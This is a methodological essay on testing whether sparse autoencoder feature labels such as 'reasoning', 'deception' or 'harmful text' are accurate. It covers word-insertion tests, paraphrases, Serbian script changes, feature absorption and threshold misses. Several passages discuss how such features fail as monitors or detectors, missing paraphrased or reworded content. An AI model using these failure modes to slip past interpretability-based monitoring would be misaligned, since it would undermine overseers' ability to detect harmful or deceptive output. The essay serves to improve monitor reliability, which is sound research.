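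This objection has much less force for language models. Apart from rounding errors, the same model gives the same activation to the same text every time. It doesn't get tired, and each sentence can be run separately so that earlier items can't affect later ones. This makes very large tests practical. *From Input to Output*, for example, tests features on the entire vocabulary. One of its features had 45 top-activating examples on Neuronpedia, mostly of the word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples.

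Regression is the better method when the properties are easy to measure and vary freely in ordinary text, as frequency, token position, number of tokens and surprisal do. A million natural sentences will contain common and rare words at every position, so a regression can estimate the shape of each relationship as well as its size. Most features are inactive on most text, however, so a straight line fits their activations badly. Modelling whether the feature fires and how strongly it fires as two separate outcomes usually works better, as does using the value before ReLU.

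Properties that nearly always occur together are harder to separate. If two predictors have a correlation of *r*, the number of sentences needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about ten when *r* is 0.95. A model can easily process ten times as many sentences, so the larger sample alone isn't a serious obstacle.

Measurement error is more serious, because extra data doesn't reduce the bias it causes. Suppose that the "deception" feature really responds only to courtroom vocabulary, that deception and courtroom vocabulary have a correlation of 0.8 in the corpus, and that the researcher measures deception perfectly. The measure of courtroom vocabulary is a rough word list, and only 70% of its variation is real. With all variables on the same standardised scale, the correct coefficients are 0 for deception and 1 for courtroom vocabulary. The regression will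 instead give about

$$\beta_{\text{deception}} = \frac{0.8 - \sqrt{0.7}\,(0.8\sqrt{0.7})}{1 - (0.8\sqrt{0.7})^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.552} \approx 0.43$$

and 0.55 for courtroom vocabulary. Deception gets credit for the part of courtroom vocabulary that the word list misses. With a million sentences, the margin of error around 0.43 would be tiny, and the false label would look very well supported.

Topic, register and tone are hard to measure well, and they are the properties most likely to occur together with an abstract label. They therefore need a designed contrast, such as an honest courtroom scene and a dishonest dinner party. If a corpus has no such passages, regression relies on the assumption that the effects are additive. A two-by-two design can test that assumption.

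The two methods also work well in sequence. When Treiman and colleagues studied spelling in 1995, they ran regressions on two sets of more than 1,000 words each, then designed experiments on the same question, and the results agreed. For a feature, the experimenter can first run a regression on natural text to find which of the easily measured properties affect its activation. If frequency and position have almost no effect on the "deception" feature, the experimenter can match words less closely on both. That leaves many more words to choose from and makes it easier to find a neutral verb that fits the courtroom and the dinner party equally well.

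## Testing whether surface words alone activate the feature

A quicker check can sometimes rule out a label before a full set of matched items is written. The simplest alternative to an abstract label is that the feature responds to a few particular words. If a feature labelled "reasoning" really responds to *therefore* and *wait*, putting those words into a passage about gardening should activate it.

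Ma, Liang, Chen and Sojoudi ran this check on a large scale in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026). Most of the features they tested responded to the inserted words, and none of the others they examined met their criteria for representing reasoning. But the experiment lacks two controls that a psycholinguist would expect, so it is stronger evidence against some labels than against others.

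### Choosing the candidates

Researchers often look for reasoning features by running an SAE on text with and without reasoning, then picking the features whose activations differ most. Others start from the SAE itself. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, calls each decoder direction a "reasoning vector".

Ma, Liang and colleagues reproduced the first approach. They took reasoning text from two datasets of worked answers, one of hard mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions (General Inquiry), and other text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers. They used 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the standardised difference between a feature's averages for the two kinds of text, and kept the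 top 100. The average *d* of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset), so the features separated the two kinds of text.

However, worked answers differ from the Pile in much more than reasoning. They cover different subjects, and many are written in the first person and announce each step before taking it. Comparing worked answers with short answers to the same questions would at least have held the subject constant, leaving fewer differences besides reasoning that could explain why a feature became a candidate.

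The two datasets also yielded mostly different features. In the six Gemma 3 configurations where the researchers compared the lists, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both lists, so this small overlap is evidence against most of the candidates even before the word-insertion test.

### Inserting the words

For each candidate feature, Ma, Liang and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them. They then inserted some of the highest-ranked tokens into 500 passages from the Pile and compared its activations with those on 500 passages without the insertion.

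They tried eight ways of doing this. The simplest put three tokens at the start of the passage. Others scattered the three tokens through the text, replaced random words with them, or inserted short sequences of two or three tokens. Some also brought along the words that usually come before the token. For each feature they kept the method with the largest effect and used its *d* to assign one of four classes. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals:

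| Class | Effect of insertion (*d*) | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 |

The total of 1,400 counts some features twice because they were selected using both datasets. About three-quarters responded at least weakly, and 44% responded strongly. The share that responded ranged from 45% to 90% across configurations.

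The abstract gives that range for all 22 configurations, but including the eight described in the appendices widens it to between 43% and 96%. Six of those eight use other models, including two Gemma 2 models in which only 1% to 8% of the candidates showed a large effect, compared with 23% to 66% in the main configurations. These features commonly depend on a few words, but the strength of that dependence varies greatly with the model and its SAE.

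A "context-dependent" feature may still respond only to surface words. One such feature fires on *I*, but only in the phrase "First, I need to". Inserting *I* by itself into a news story would barely activate it, so the feature can pass the insertion test even though it detects a fixed phrase.

This may explain an odd pattern in the appendices. The researchers measured how much of each feature's total activation came from its top 30 tokens. Candidates from the general questions were more concentrated on a few tokens than candidates from the mathematics problems, but responded to insertion less often in five of the seven pairs of model and layer. If those tokens activate the general-question candidates only within a phrase, a test that mostly inserts single tokens will miss many of these candidates.

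### Searching for counterexamples

The second stage was meant to catch such cases. Ma, Liang and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration, 248 in all, and gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated it. They used Gemini to generate hypotheses about what the feature might detect and then to write two kinds of counterexample. A *false positive* is a passage that contains no reasoning but activates the feature at more than 50% of its maximum activation on the reasoning text. A *false negative* is a paraphrase of a strongly activating passage that keeps the reasoning but activates the feature at less than 5% of that maximum.

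Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each. It then classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and 236 as confounds with high confidence. The extra models and rankings in the appendices bring the total to 374 analyses, none of which found a genuine reasoning feature.

In one convincing counterexample, a feature reached an activation of about 677 both on a passage about solving a problem and on one that begins "First, I need to wipe the table". It did not activate on a paraphrase that divides nine cookies among three friends without using the phrase "First, I need to". That phrase is clearly a better label for the feature than "reasoning".

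Other counterexamples are more doubtful. In one "non-reasoning" passage, the narrator has to hide before the guards come back and works out that this means reaching a ventilation shaft and opening its grate with a knife. In another, someone checks whether a car's tyres are properly inflated by looking up the recommended pressure. Many readers would call both of these practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases, meanwhile, lose reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original, the writer plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase just states where the ethical risks are greatest, so a reasoning feature should stop firing on it.

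Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The study reports no human ratings of whether a passage contains reasoning. Such ratings would be easy to collect and would show how many of the counterexamples are valid.

A search for failures can also show that they exist without measuring how common they are. If a feature wrongly fired on one in ten of the passages Gemini writes, Gemini would still find at least three false positives in 50 attempts about 89% of the time. The failures seem to have been more common than that. The appendix gives the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two. For those features, at least three of the ten attempts at each kind of counterexample must have succeeded.

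Gemini wrote these passages to fool the feature, but someone who wants to use the feature as a monitor needs its error rate on the text it will read. A search could provide part of the answer if the experimenter stopped revising the hypothesis, had the model write 100 new passages from it, and counted every result, including those where the feature behaved correctly.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

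Ma, Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect these results. Passages of reasoning share a few stable cues, such as the word *wait*, but otherwise vary widely in wording and in how they break a problem into steps. Training an SAE penalizes activation, and the researchers show that such a penalty can preserve the cue and discard the rest.

They model the internal state on a passage of reasoning as

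$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where *v*₁ is the direction of the cue and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between passages. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. The researchers then give the SAE ideal conditions, with one feature pointing exactly along each of the *k* directions, so that without a penalty it could reconstruct *h* perfectly.

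With a penalty of λ on the total activation, the best solution moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2. The variable part is divided among many coordinates with a typical size of only *b*/√(*k* − 1), and as *k* grows, nearly all of them fall below the cutoff. If *z* is the list of activations the SAE ends up with, the theorem bounds how much of the variable part survives:

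$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_{2:k}\|^2 \;\le\; b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength however many other directions there are. If the variable part is spread over 100 directions, at most 48% of its squared size survives, and over 900 directions, at most 0.3% does. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the *k* strongest features at each token.

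The theorem applies to any stable direction, whether or not *v*₁ represents a word. If all passages of reasoning also shared a direction that represented reasoning itself, the SAE would preserve that direction too. So the theorem shows what happens if reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is the point in dispute. The researchers describe the model as deliberately simplified and use it to motivate the experiments. The theorem is a good reason to be suspicious of labels for varied, high-level behaviour, including "deception", but each feature still needs a test.

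### The missing controls

Chance has little effect on the results here, even though only the strongest of eight insertion methods is kept. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that didn't respond at all would reach a *d* of 0.2 in only about one comparison in 1,300, or at most 0.6% of the time over eight tries. Because only the strongest result counts, a feature is classed as "token-driven" if at least one of the eight insertions had a large effect, even if the other seven did nothing.

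The statistical test is more likely to miss real effects than to produce false ones. The researchers inserted tokens into the same passages that served as the baseline, but compared the two groups as if they were unrelated. Suppose a feature's activation has a standard deviation of 10 across passages, and the insertion raises it by about 1 in every passage. Then *d* is only 0.1, so the feature counts as context-dependent even though its activation rose in every passage. A paired analysis, which measures the change within each passage, would easily detect the effect.

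A more serious problem is that the study never inserts unrelated words. Besides adding a cue, putting three tokens at the start of a passage makes the text less natural, shifts every later word by three positions, and gives the feature more tokens to fire on. In the one configuration where the researchers compared the methods, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Activations at the start of a text can also be unusual for other reasons, as with the coffee feature that fired on the opening marker. If *table*, *green* and *seven* had raised the activation as much as *wait*, *but* and *let*, that would be evidence that the feature responds to disruption rather than to those particular words. The unrelated words should match the cues in frequency and number of tokens, and be inserted in the same places.

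This control probably wouldn't overturn the largest effects. In the Gemma 3 4B configurations on mathematics problems, insertion had an average *d* of 1.4 to 1.5, which is hard to attribute to inserting arbitrary words. The control could matter a great deal for the 255 weakly token-driven candidates, which never reached the second stage. Some of them may represent more than words but also respond slightly to a cue, or to any disruption.

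Comparing the effect of insertion with the feature's response to real reasoning would also help. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, tested with the mathematics problems, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. The inserted words therefore reproduced 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text when measured by averages, but only 36% when measured by medians. A few features with very large activations probably account for most of the averages, and for a typical feature, much of the response to reasoning text remained unexplained.

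The study also lacks a *positive control*, a case where the experimenter already knows the effect is present. A chemist who finds no lead in 374 water samples should also test a sample with lead added, in case the equipment can't detect it. The equivalent here is a feature whose label is known to be correct, which should pass both stages. Without one, the result of zero out of 374 could mean either that none of the candidates represented reasoning or that no feature could have passed.

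The positive control has to be about as abstract as the label under test. A feature for French text would fail the insertion test even if its label were perfect, because three French words in an English passage are French text. For "reasoning", the experimenter could build an artificial feature by having people rate how much reasoning each passage contains, then using the ratings in place of activations. If Gemini could find three false positives and three false negatives for this feature, the criteria would be too strict for any feature to meet. If the ratings passed, the zero would be much more informative.

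Ma, Liang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations. They leave open whether a model represents reasoning across many features or in a nonlinear way. They also allow that some features may respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself, and the first stage would tend to remove these features. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test, and their results support that advice despite the missing controls.

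### A better insertion test

A better test varies the reasoning and the cue separately and adds a neutral word for comparison. As with "deception", the experimenter first has to decide what "reasoning" means. Suppose it means that the text draws a conclusion from facts it has stated. One item could use these two openings:

- The bus held 40 and 43 people came.
- We took bus 40 and 43 people came.

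Both openings continue with "Three of them had to walk." This follows from the numbers in the first opening, but after the second it is just something that happened. The openings have the same number of words and the same numbers in the same places.

Each version then appears three times: as it stands, with *wait* before the last sentence ("Wait, three of them had to walk"), and with *look* in the same position. *Wait* is the cue. *Look* is also a four-letter verb that can open a remark, although the experimenter would still need to check its frequency and how the tokeniser splits it. These invented averages show how a feature with a good label might respond:

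| Word before the last sentence | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| *look* | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| *wait* | 4.0 | 1.4 |

An experiment that only inserted *wait* into text without reasoning would show activation rising from 0.3 to 1.4. If the standard deviation were 2, *d* would be 0.55 and the feature would count as partially token-driven. But *look* accounts for 0.8 of that 1.1 rise, leaving only 0.3 specific to *wait*. A valid conclusion adds at least 2.6 in every row, so "reasoning" describes this feature far better than "the word *wait*" does.

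In the passages with *wait* but no valid conclusion, the word also fits its sentence better than it would if inserted at random. Another set could use *wait* in its other sense, as in "We had to wait for the bus". A feature that detects the word should also activate on these passages, but a feature for remarks that interrupt a train of thought should not.

When the suspected cue is a phrase, the experimenter should insert the whole phrase into the test sentence. For example, "First, I need to wipe the table" can be paired with the neutral sentence "Sadly, I had to wipe the table." To test the concept without its cue, the experimenter can take a real passage of reasoning and delete only the cue. This changes the text much less than Gemini's paraphrases, which replaced nearly all the wording and sometimes lost the reasoning too.

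A unit may respond when the model is about to produce a particular word, even if that word isn't in the passage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word *John* in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. Inserting words from its top-activating passages might never reveal what those passages have in common. An experimenter should therefore also check which words a feature promotes and include passages where the concept is present but those words are unlikely to come next.

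### Comparing a detector with keyword search

If a feature will serve as a detector, the experimenter can test the rival label "a handful of words" by running the feature and a keyword search on the same passages and comparing their accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with keyword search in their November 2026 study of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote. The neurons needed no further training. They generally beat keyword search but usually lost to trained classifiers. They also generally beat a similarity search of the text itself, which typically ranks passages by how closely their overall content resembles an example or description.

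Beating both kinds of search is useful evidence that the neurons do more than match a short list of words. It doesn't show that they respond to harm, because a neuron might respond to hundreds of words that the list left out, or to a style common in harmful text. A stronger comparison would take its keywords from the neuron's own top-activating tokens, as Ma, Liang and colleagues did when choosing tokens to insert, or train a simple classifier on word counts alone.

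Overall accuracy can also hide how a neuron performs on the cases that distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a test has 1,000 passages, and in 900 of them the keywords are present exactly when the text is harmful. The other 100 are split between harmful requests that avoid the keywords and harmless passages that contain them, such as a safety leaflet about poisons. Keyword search gets all 900 right and all 100 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. A neuron that gets 94% of the 900 and 74% of the 100 right has an accuracy of 92%, only two percentage points higher despite its much better performance on the 100.

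Those 100 passages should therefore have a separate score. They serve the same purpose as the close negatives in label scoring, but they include both harmful text without the keywords and harmless text with them. A developer can reasonably deploy a detector that only slightly outperforms keywords if it is cheap to run and catches some extra cases. But to support the label "harmful text", the detector has to do well on the passages that a keyword list misclassifies.

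## Testing whether the feature follows the meaning when the wording changes

Inserting words into unrelated text tests whether those words are enough to activate a feature. The converse test keeps the content the label describes and changes the wording. If a feature labelled "deception" fires on "Mara broke the vase. She said the cat did it", it should also fire on "After knocking over the vase, Mara blamed the cat", and a failure to do so counts as a miss.

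Good paraphrases are hard to write. Some that Gemini wrote for the reasoning features no longer contained the reasoning. A paraphrase also tends to change word order, length and tone all at once, so if the feature doesn't activate, it's unclear which change was responsible. It helps to use examples where one property can change by itself.

### One language in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *Beograd* and *Београд* are the same word (Belgrade), and a program can convert a text from one script to the other without losing anything. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used this to change the characters a model reads while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

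Karne started with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of news, educational and travel texts with professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic script and Serbian in Latin script. Each of these four versions comes in three conditions, for a total of 3,600 texts: the original, a paraphrase, and an unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length is within three words of the original's.

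Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. They found that the meaning had changed in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases. Without the corrections, a feature that correctly did not activate on those texts could have been counted as missing them.

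Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features that fire on both, divided by the number that fire on either, which is the same calculation as IoU. These are the averages over all the model's layers:

| What differs between the two texts | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
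| Wording | English and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the content | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Texts activate about 22 features on average in one middle layer. If two texts each activate 22, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12 features, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share about 5. The overlap for shared content peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

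An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have little in common except their content, so shared content probably explains most of the difference between 0.13 and 0.39. But that shared content might be little more than the topic, because the unrelated sentences differ in topic as well as in what they claim. Pairing each sentence with one that makes a different claim about the same topic would show how much of the overlap depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

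### Misses in Serbian

An overlap between sets of features doesn't test any particular label. To test individual labels, Karne looked up a feature's label on Neuronpedia whenever the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model removed labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving ones such as "Olympic athletes" and "diseases and conditions". Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

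| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases and an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences. They also missed Serbian sentences written in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin script (confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), so meaning can't explain that difference. At layer 16, the miss rates for the two scripts were practically equal.

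The unrelated sentences show how selective the features are. At layer 53, the features fired on about 5% of them. At layer 16, they fired on about 22% of the unrelated English sentences, so some features in that layer respond to much more than one topic.

Two smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern. In the smallest model, at the last layer Karne tested, the features missed 5.9% of the English paraphrases and 53.8% of the Serbian sentences.

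Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. In a large public web crawl, 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian, and Serbian text online is probably more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the text becomes rarer. But three languages are too few to test this explanation properly, and Karne presents it only as consistent with the data.

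### Weighing the Serbian result

Karne chose features that fire on English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage. A feature that responds to the English word *skier* and its Russian equivalent, but not to the Serbian word, would be selected but miss every Serbian sentence about skiers. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. Selecting features on Serbian and Russian and then counting the misses in English would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

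The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection, and the selection used one language in each script. The difference between 34.6% and 25.6% is therefore the study's strongest evidence that a change of form alone can stop a feature from activating.

Reading activations only at the last token can also produce misses. A feature for Olympic athletes might fire at the word for "skier" in every language but stay active until the end of the sentence only in English and Russian. Karne compared the last token with averages and maxima over the whole sentence, and only the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones. But that comparison measured the overlap between feature sets, so a monitor that reads every token could have quite different miss rates.

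Tokenisation is another possible cause. The model's tokeniser splits Serbian into about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin, compared with 1.2 for English. The difference in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, so it is probably not responsible. The model might still recognise a word less reliably when the tokeniser splits it into unfamiliar pieces.

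All the labels came from Neuronpedia, but two models wrote them. At layer 53, the Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate with Claude Sonnet's labels and 1.36 times with Gemini Flash Lite's. The labels only determined which features stayed in the analysis, and removing this filter gave similar ratios, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The miss rates therefore describe the features, and a miss is evidence against a label only if the sentence contains what the label names.

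Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top-activating examples, but in only 58% was the labelled concept at least partly present in the missed sentence. One feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands but missed the Cyrillic version. The sentence has nothing to do with preparedness, so the miss doesn't contradict the label, but the three activations do.

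This means that 30.1% is not the rate at which the features miss their labelled concepts. To calculate that rate, we would also need to know how often the concept is present when the feature fires. If it were present in 58% of the misses and 90% of the hits, the rate would be

$$\frac{0.301 \times 0.58}{0.301 \times 0.58 + 0.699 \times 0.90} \approx 22\%$$

Judging a sample of hits as well as the misses would supply the missing number. Karne did the judging alone and could see which script each feature had missed, so a better test would also use several judges who don't know which texts activated the feature.

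### Feature sensitivity

An inaccurate label and an unreliable feature can both cause misses. To separate these causes, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests features without using labels. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 short passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, the researchers also included automatic labels in the prompt, and fewer of the new passages activated the features. After reading samples, they believe this happened because some labels were too general.

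When the method was applied to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 82 (6%) of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Features with high label scores were therefore usually reliable, but not always.

The researchers also checked whether the new passages should have activated the features. Annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini explains few of these misses, although some passages put the relevant word so near the start that little context came before it.

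The results cover only some of each SAE's features. The researchers required at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and dropped features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the sampled features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million, so rare features and those that need a long context are largely missing. The remaining features had an average sensitivity of 0.92–0.94 in the smaller SAEs and 0.85–0.87 in the larger ones. An auditor who uses a larger SAE to get more specific labels may therefore get less reliable features.

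High sensitivity doesn't show that a feature follows meaning, because the new passages keep whatever the examples have in common, including their vocabulary. If every example contains the word *watermelon*, the new passages will too, and a feature for the word will score as well as a feature for the fruit. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs passages that describe the fruit without using the word, such as "She cut the huge green fruit into red slices and spat out the black seeds".

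### Rewriting a text to remove the labelled content

An experimenter can also remove the labelled content and leave the rest of the text alone, which should lower the activation. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in October with features that help identify AI-written text. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a document and one feature's label, and asked it to paraphrase the document to remove only that feature. They measured how far the feature's activation fell, on a scale where 1 means it disappeared, and compared this with the change in the other active features.

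The other features serve as a control, because any rewriting disturbs some activations. For labels with a score above 0.7, the targeted features fell by 0.37 to 0.74 on average, depending on the detector and the documents, while the others fell by 0.07 to 0.27. For one detector on a mixed collection of documents, the falls were 0.63 for targeted features and 0.27 for the others. When labels with any score were included, the falls were 0.25 and 0.22, so the rewriting lowered the targeted features only slightly more than the others. Label scores therefore seem to help in choosing labels that people can act on, even though the scores can't distinguish a label from a close rival.

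When a feature stays active after a rewrite, the label may be wrong or the rewriter may have failed to remove the content it describes. For single features, the falls ranged from 0.01 for "punctuation marks" to 0.66 for forms of the verb *to be*. The fall for punctuation was probably small because it is hardly possible to remove all the punctuation from a document without ruining it. Many of the study's labels name a word or symbol, such as "thorough", and a simple search can check whether the rewriter removed it. For a label like "deception", people have to read the text to check.

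Removing a lie usually removes the word *lied* too, so this test works best alongside a paraphrase that keeps the lie but drops the word. The activation should remain after the paraphrase and fall after the removal.

### Feature absorption

A feature can fail to fire on the content it represents even when both the label and the paraphrase are good. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fired on most words beginning with *s* but not on *short*, although the model could spell the word. A feature that responds to variants of *short* fired instead. Its direction included a small component for "starts with S", and it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it added a similar amount of first-letter information. The researchers call this *feature absorption* because a specific feature has taken over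 part of a general feature's function.

The cause is the penalty on activation in SAE training. Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular directions of length 1, with *s* representing "starts with S" and *t* representing "short". Whenever the word *short* appears, the internal state contains both, so it includes *s* + *t*. The SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

$$1\cdot s + 1\cdot t \quad\text{(total activation 2)}, \qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{(total activation } 1.41)$$

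Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one feature instead of two and has a lower penalty. The SAE therefore learns to switch off the general feature whenever the specific one fires. The same incentive exists whenever one concept implies another. Since phishing implies deception, a "phishing" feature could absorb the deception in phishing emails, and a "deception" feature that fires on most kinds of lie would then miss those emails.

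To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a word's first letter from the model's internal state. They looked for words where the probe identified the letter correctly, showing that the information was present, but the features for that letter did not fire. They then estimated how much suppressing each active feature would affect the model's ability to name the letter. They counted a case as absorption only if one feature had a far larger estimated effect than any other and its direction overlapped with the probe's. Every SAE they tested had some absorption. They think their measure undercounts it, because it ignores cases where several features share the information or the general feature fires weakly.

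The miss rate alone is a poor guide to absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the absorption rate correlated at 0.95 with the rate of misses in which another letter-related feature fired, but at only 0.15 with the overall miss rate.

Something similar might explain some of the Serbian misses. Karne suggests that when a specific feature doesn't fire, a more general one may fire instead, such as a feature for sport rather than one for Olympic athletes. The SAE would then still represent part of the content, but less precisely. Looking at the features that fire only on the Serbian version would show whether this happens.

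### Near misses at the threshold

A small change in a feature's value can also turn it off if the value was already close to the cutoff. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs that keep only the *k* strongest features. They ran GPT-2 on texts and on paraphrases written by GPT-4o and checked by people, and sorted the active features into eight equal groups by how far each was above the cutoff on the original text. Paraphrasing turned off 94.1% of the features in the group closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it.

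Increasing *k* lets more features through, but it reduced average sensitivity from 0.645 with *k* = 32 to 0.497 with *k* = 128 for features that fire on 0.5–5% of inputs. A larger *k* moves the cutoff to where many features have similar values, so a small change is more likely to reorder them.

These exact figures may not apply to ordinary monitoring, because the researchers averaged the internal state over each text before giving it to the SAE. They also point out that some features are supposed to respond to wording, so losing such a feature after a paraphrase is not an error. In the Serbian study's SAEs, each feature has a fixed threshold instead of competing with other features to be active. In one middle layer, about one active feature in nine was within 10% of its threshold, so features can narrowly miss activating in these SAEs too.

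### What a miss can mean

Suppose a "deception" feature fires on an email that lies about a late payment but not on a paraphrase of it. In every case below, the miss rate includes this as a failure, but the explanation and remedy differ.

| Explanation | What would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase lost the content | Readers who haven't seen the activations no longer find a lie | Correct or drop the paraphrase |
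| The model didn't recognise the content | Its answers about the lie are wrong, and a probe can't detect it | Report the miss rate for this kind of text separately |
| The feature just missed its threshold | Its value before the cutoff is only slightly too low | Lower the threshold and recount the false alarms |
| A more specific feature fired instead | A probe finds the lie, and another active feature carries that information | Monitor both features |
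| The label is too broad | A narrower label predicts the misses on new texts | Use the narrower label |

The paraphrase is worth checking first, because if it no longer contains the lie, no measurement of the model can show whether the feature follows the lie. The next easiest check is the feature's value before the cutoff is applied. If that value is far too low, the experimenter can ask the model about the lie and train a probe on other examples of deception. Searching for an absorbing feature takes the most work.

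Absorption and an overly broad label are the easiest explanations to confuse, because in both cases the content is present and the labelled feature is clearly inactive. Absorption also requires another active feature to represent that content. An active "phishing" feature on the deceptive email isn't enough to show this, because it may represent only links and passwords. Suppressing the feature should also make the model worse at recognising the deception.

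Evidence for a broad label has to come from new texts, because someone can always invent a narrower label that fits the misses already found. If the feature misses several written lies, "spoken lies" might be a better label than "deception". The experimenter can test this by writing new pairs that put the same lie in a conversation and in a letter. If the feature fires on the conversations but not on the letters, the result supports the narrower label, because the new pairs could have contradicted it.

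## Treating the test sentences as a sample

A label such as "spoken lies" covers far more sentences than anyone could test. An experimenter who writes 40 pairs wants to conclude something about all the spoken lies the pairs could have used. How well 40 pairs support that conclusion depends on how much the results vary between pairs. Psychologists who ran experiments with words used to ignore this variation, and the argument that changed their practice applies at least as strongly to features.

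### Nouns and verbs

The argument began with a thought experiment that Coleman published in 1964. Clark made it famous in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell it in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. Two researchers want to know whether people perform some task, such as typing words, better with nouns or with verbs. There is actually no difference. Each researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests volunteers on them. The first finds that people do better with nouns, the second with verbs, and both results are statistically significant. The results conflict because each is true of the words that researcher picked but not of nouns and verbs in general.

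Suppose nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, and typing times for individual words have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The gap between the averages of 20 random nouns and 20 random verbs then has a standard deviation of about 13 milliseconds. If the volunteers' own noun–verb differences have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, then 100 volunteers measure the gap between the two lists with a standard error of 3 milliseconds. The difference will be significant about 65% of the time in a test that allows only for variation between volunteers. With 1,000 volunteers, this rises to about 88%, because they measure the accidental gap more precisely.

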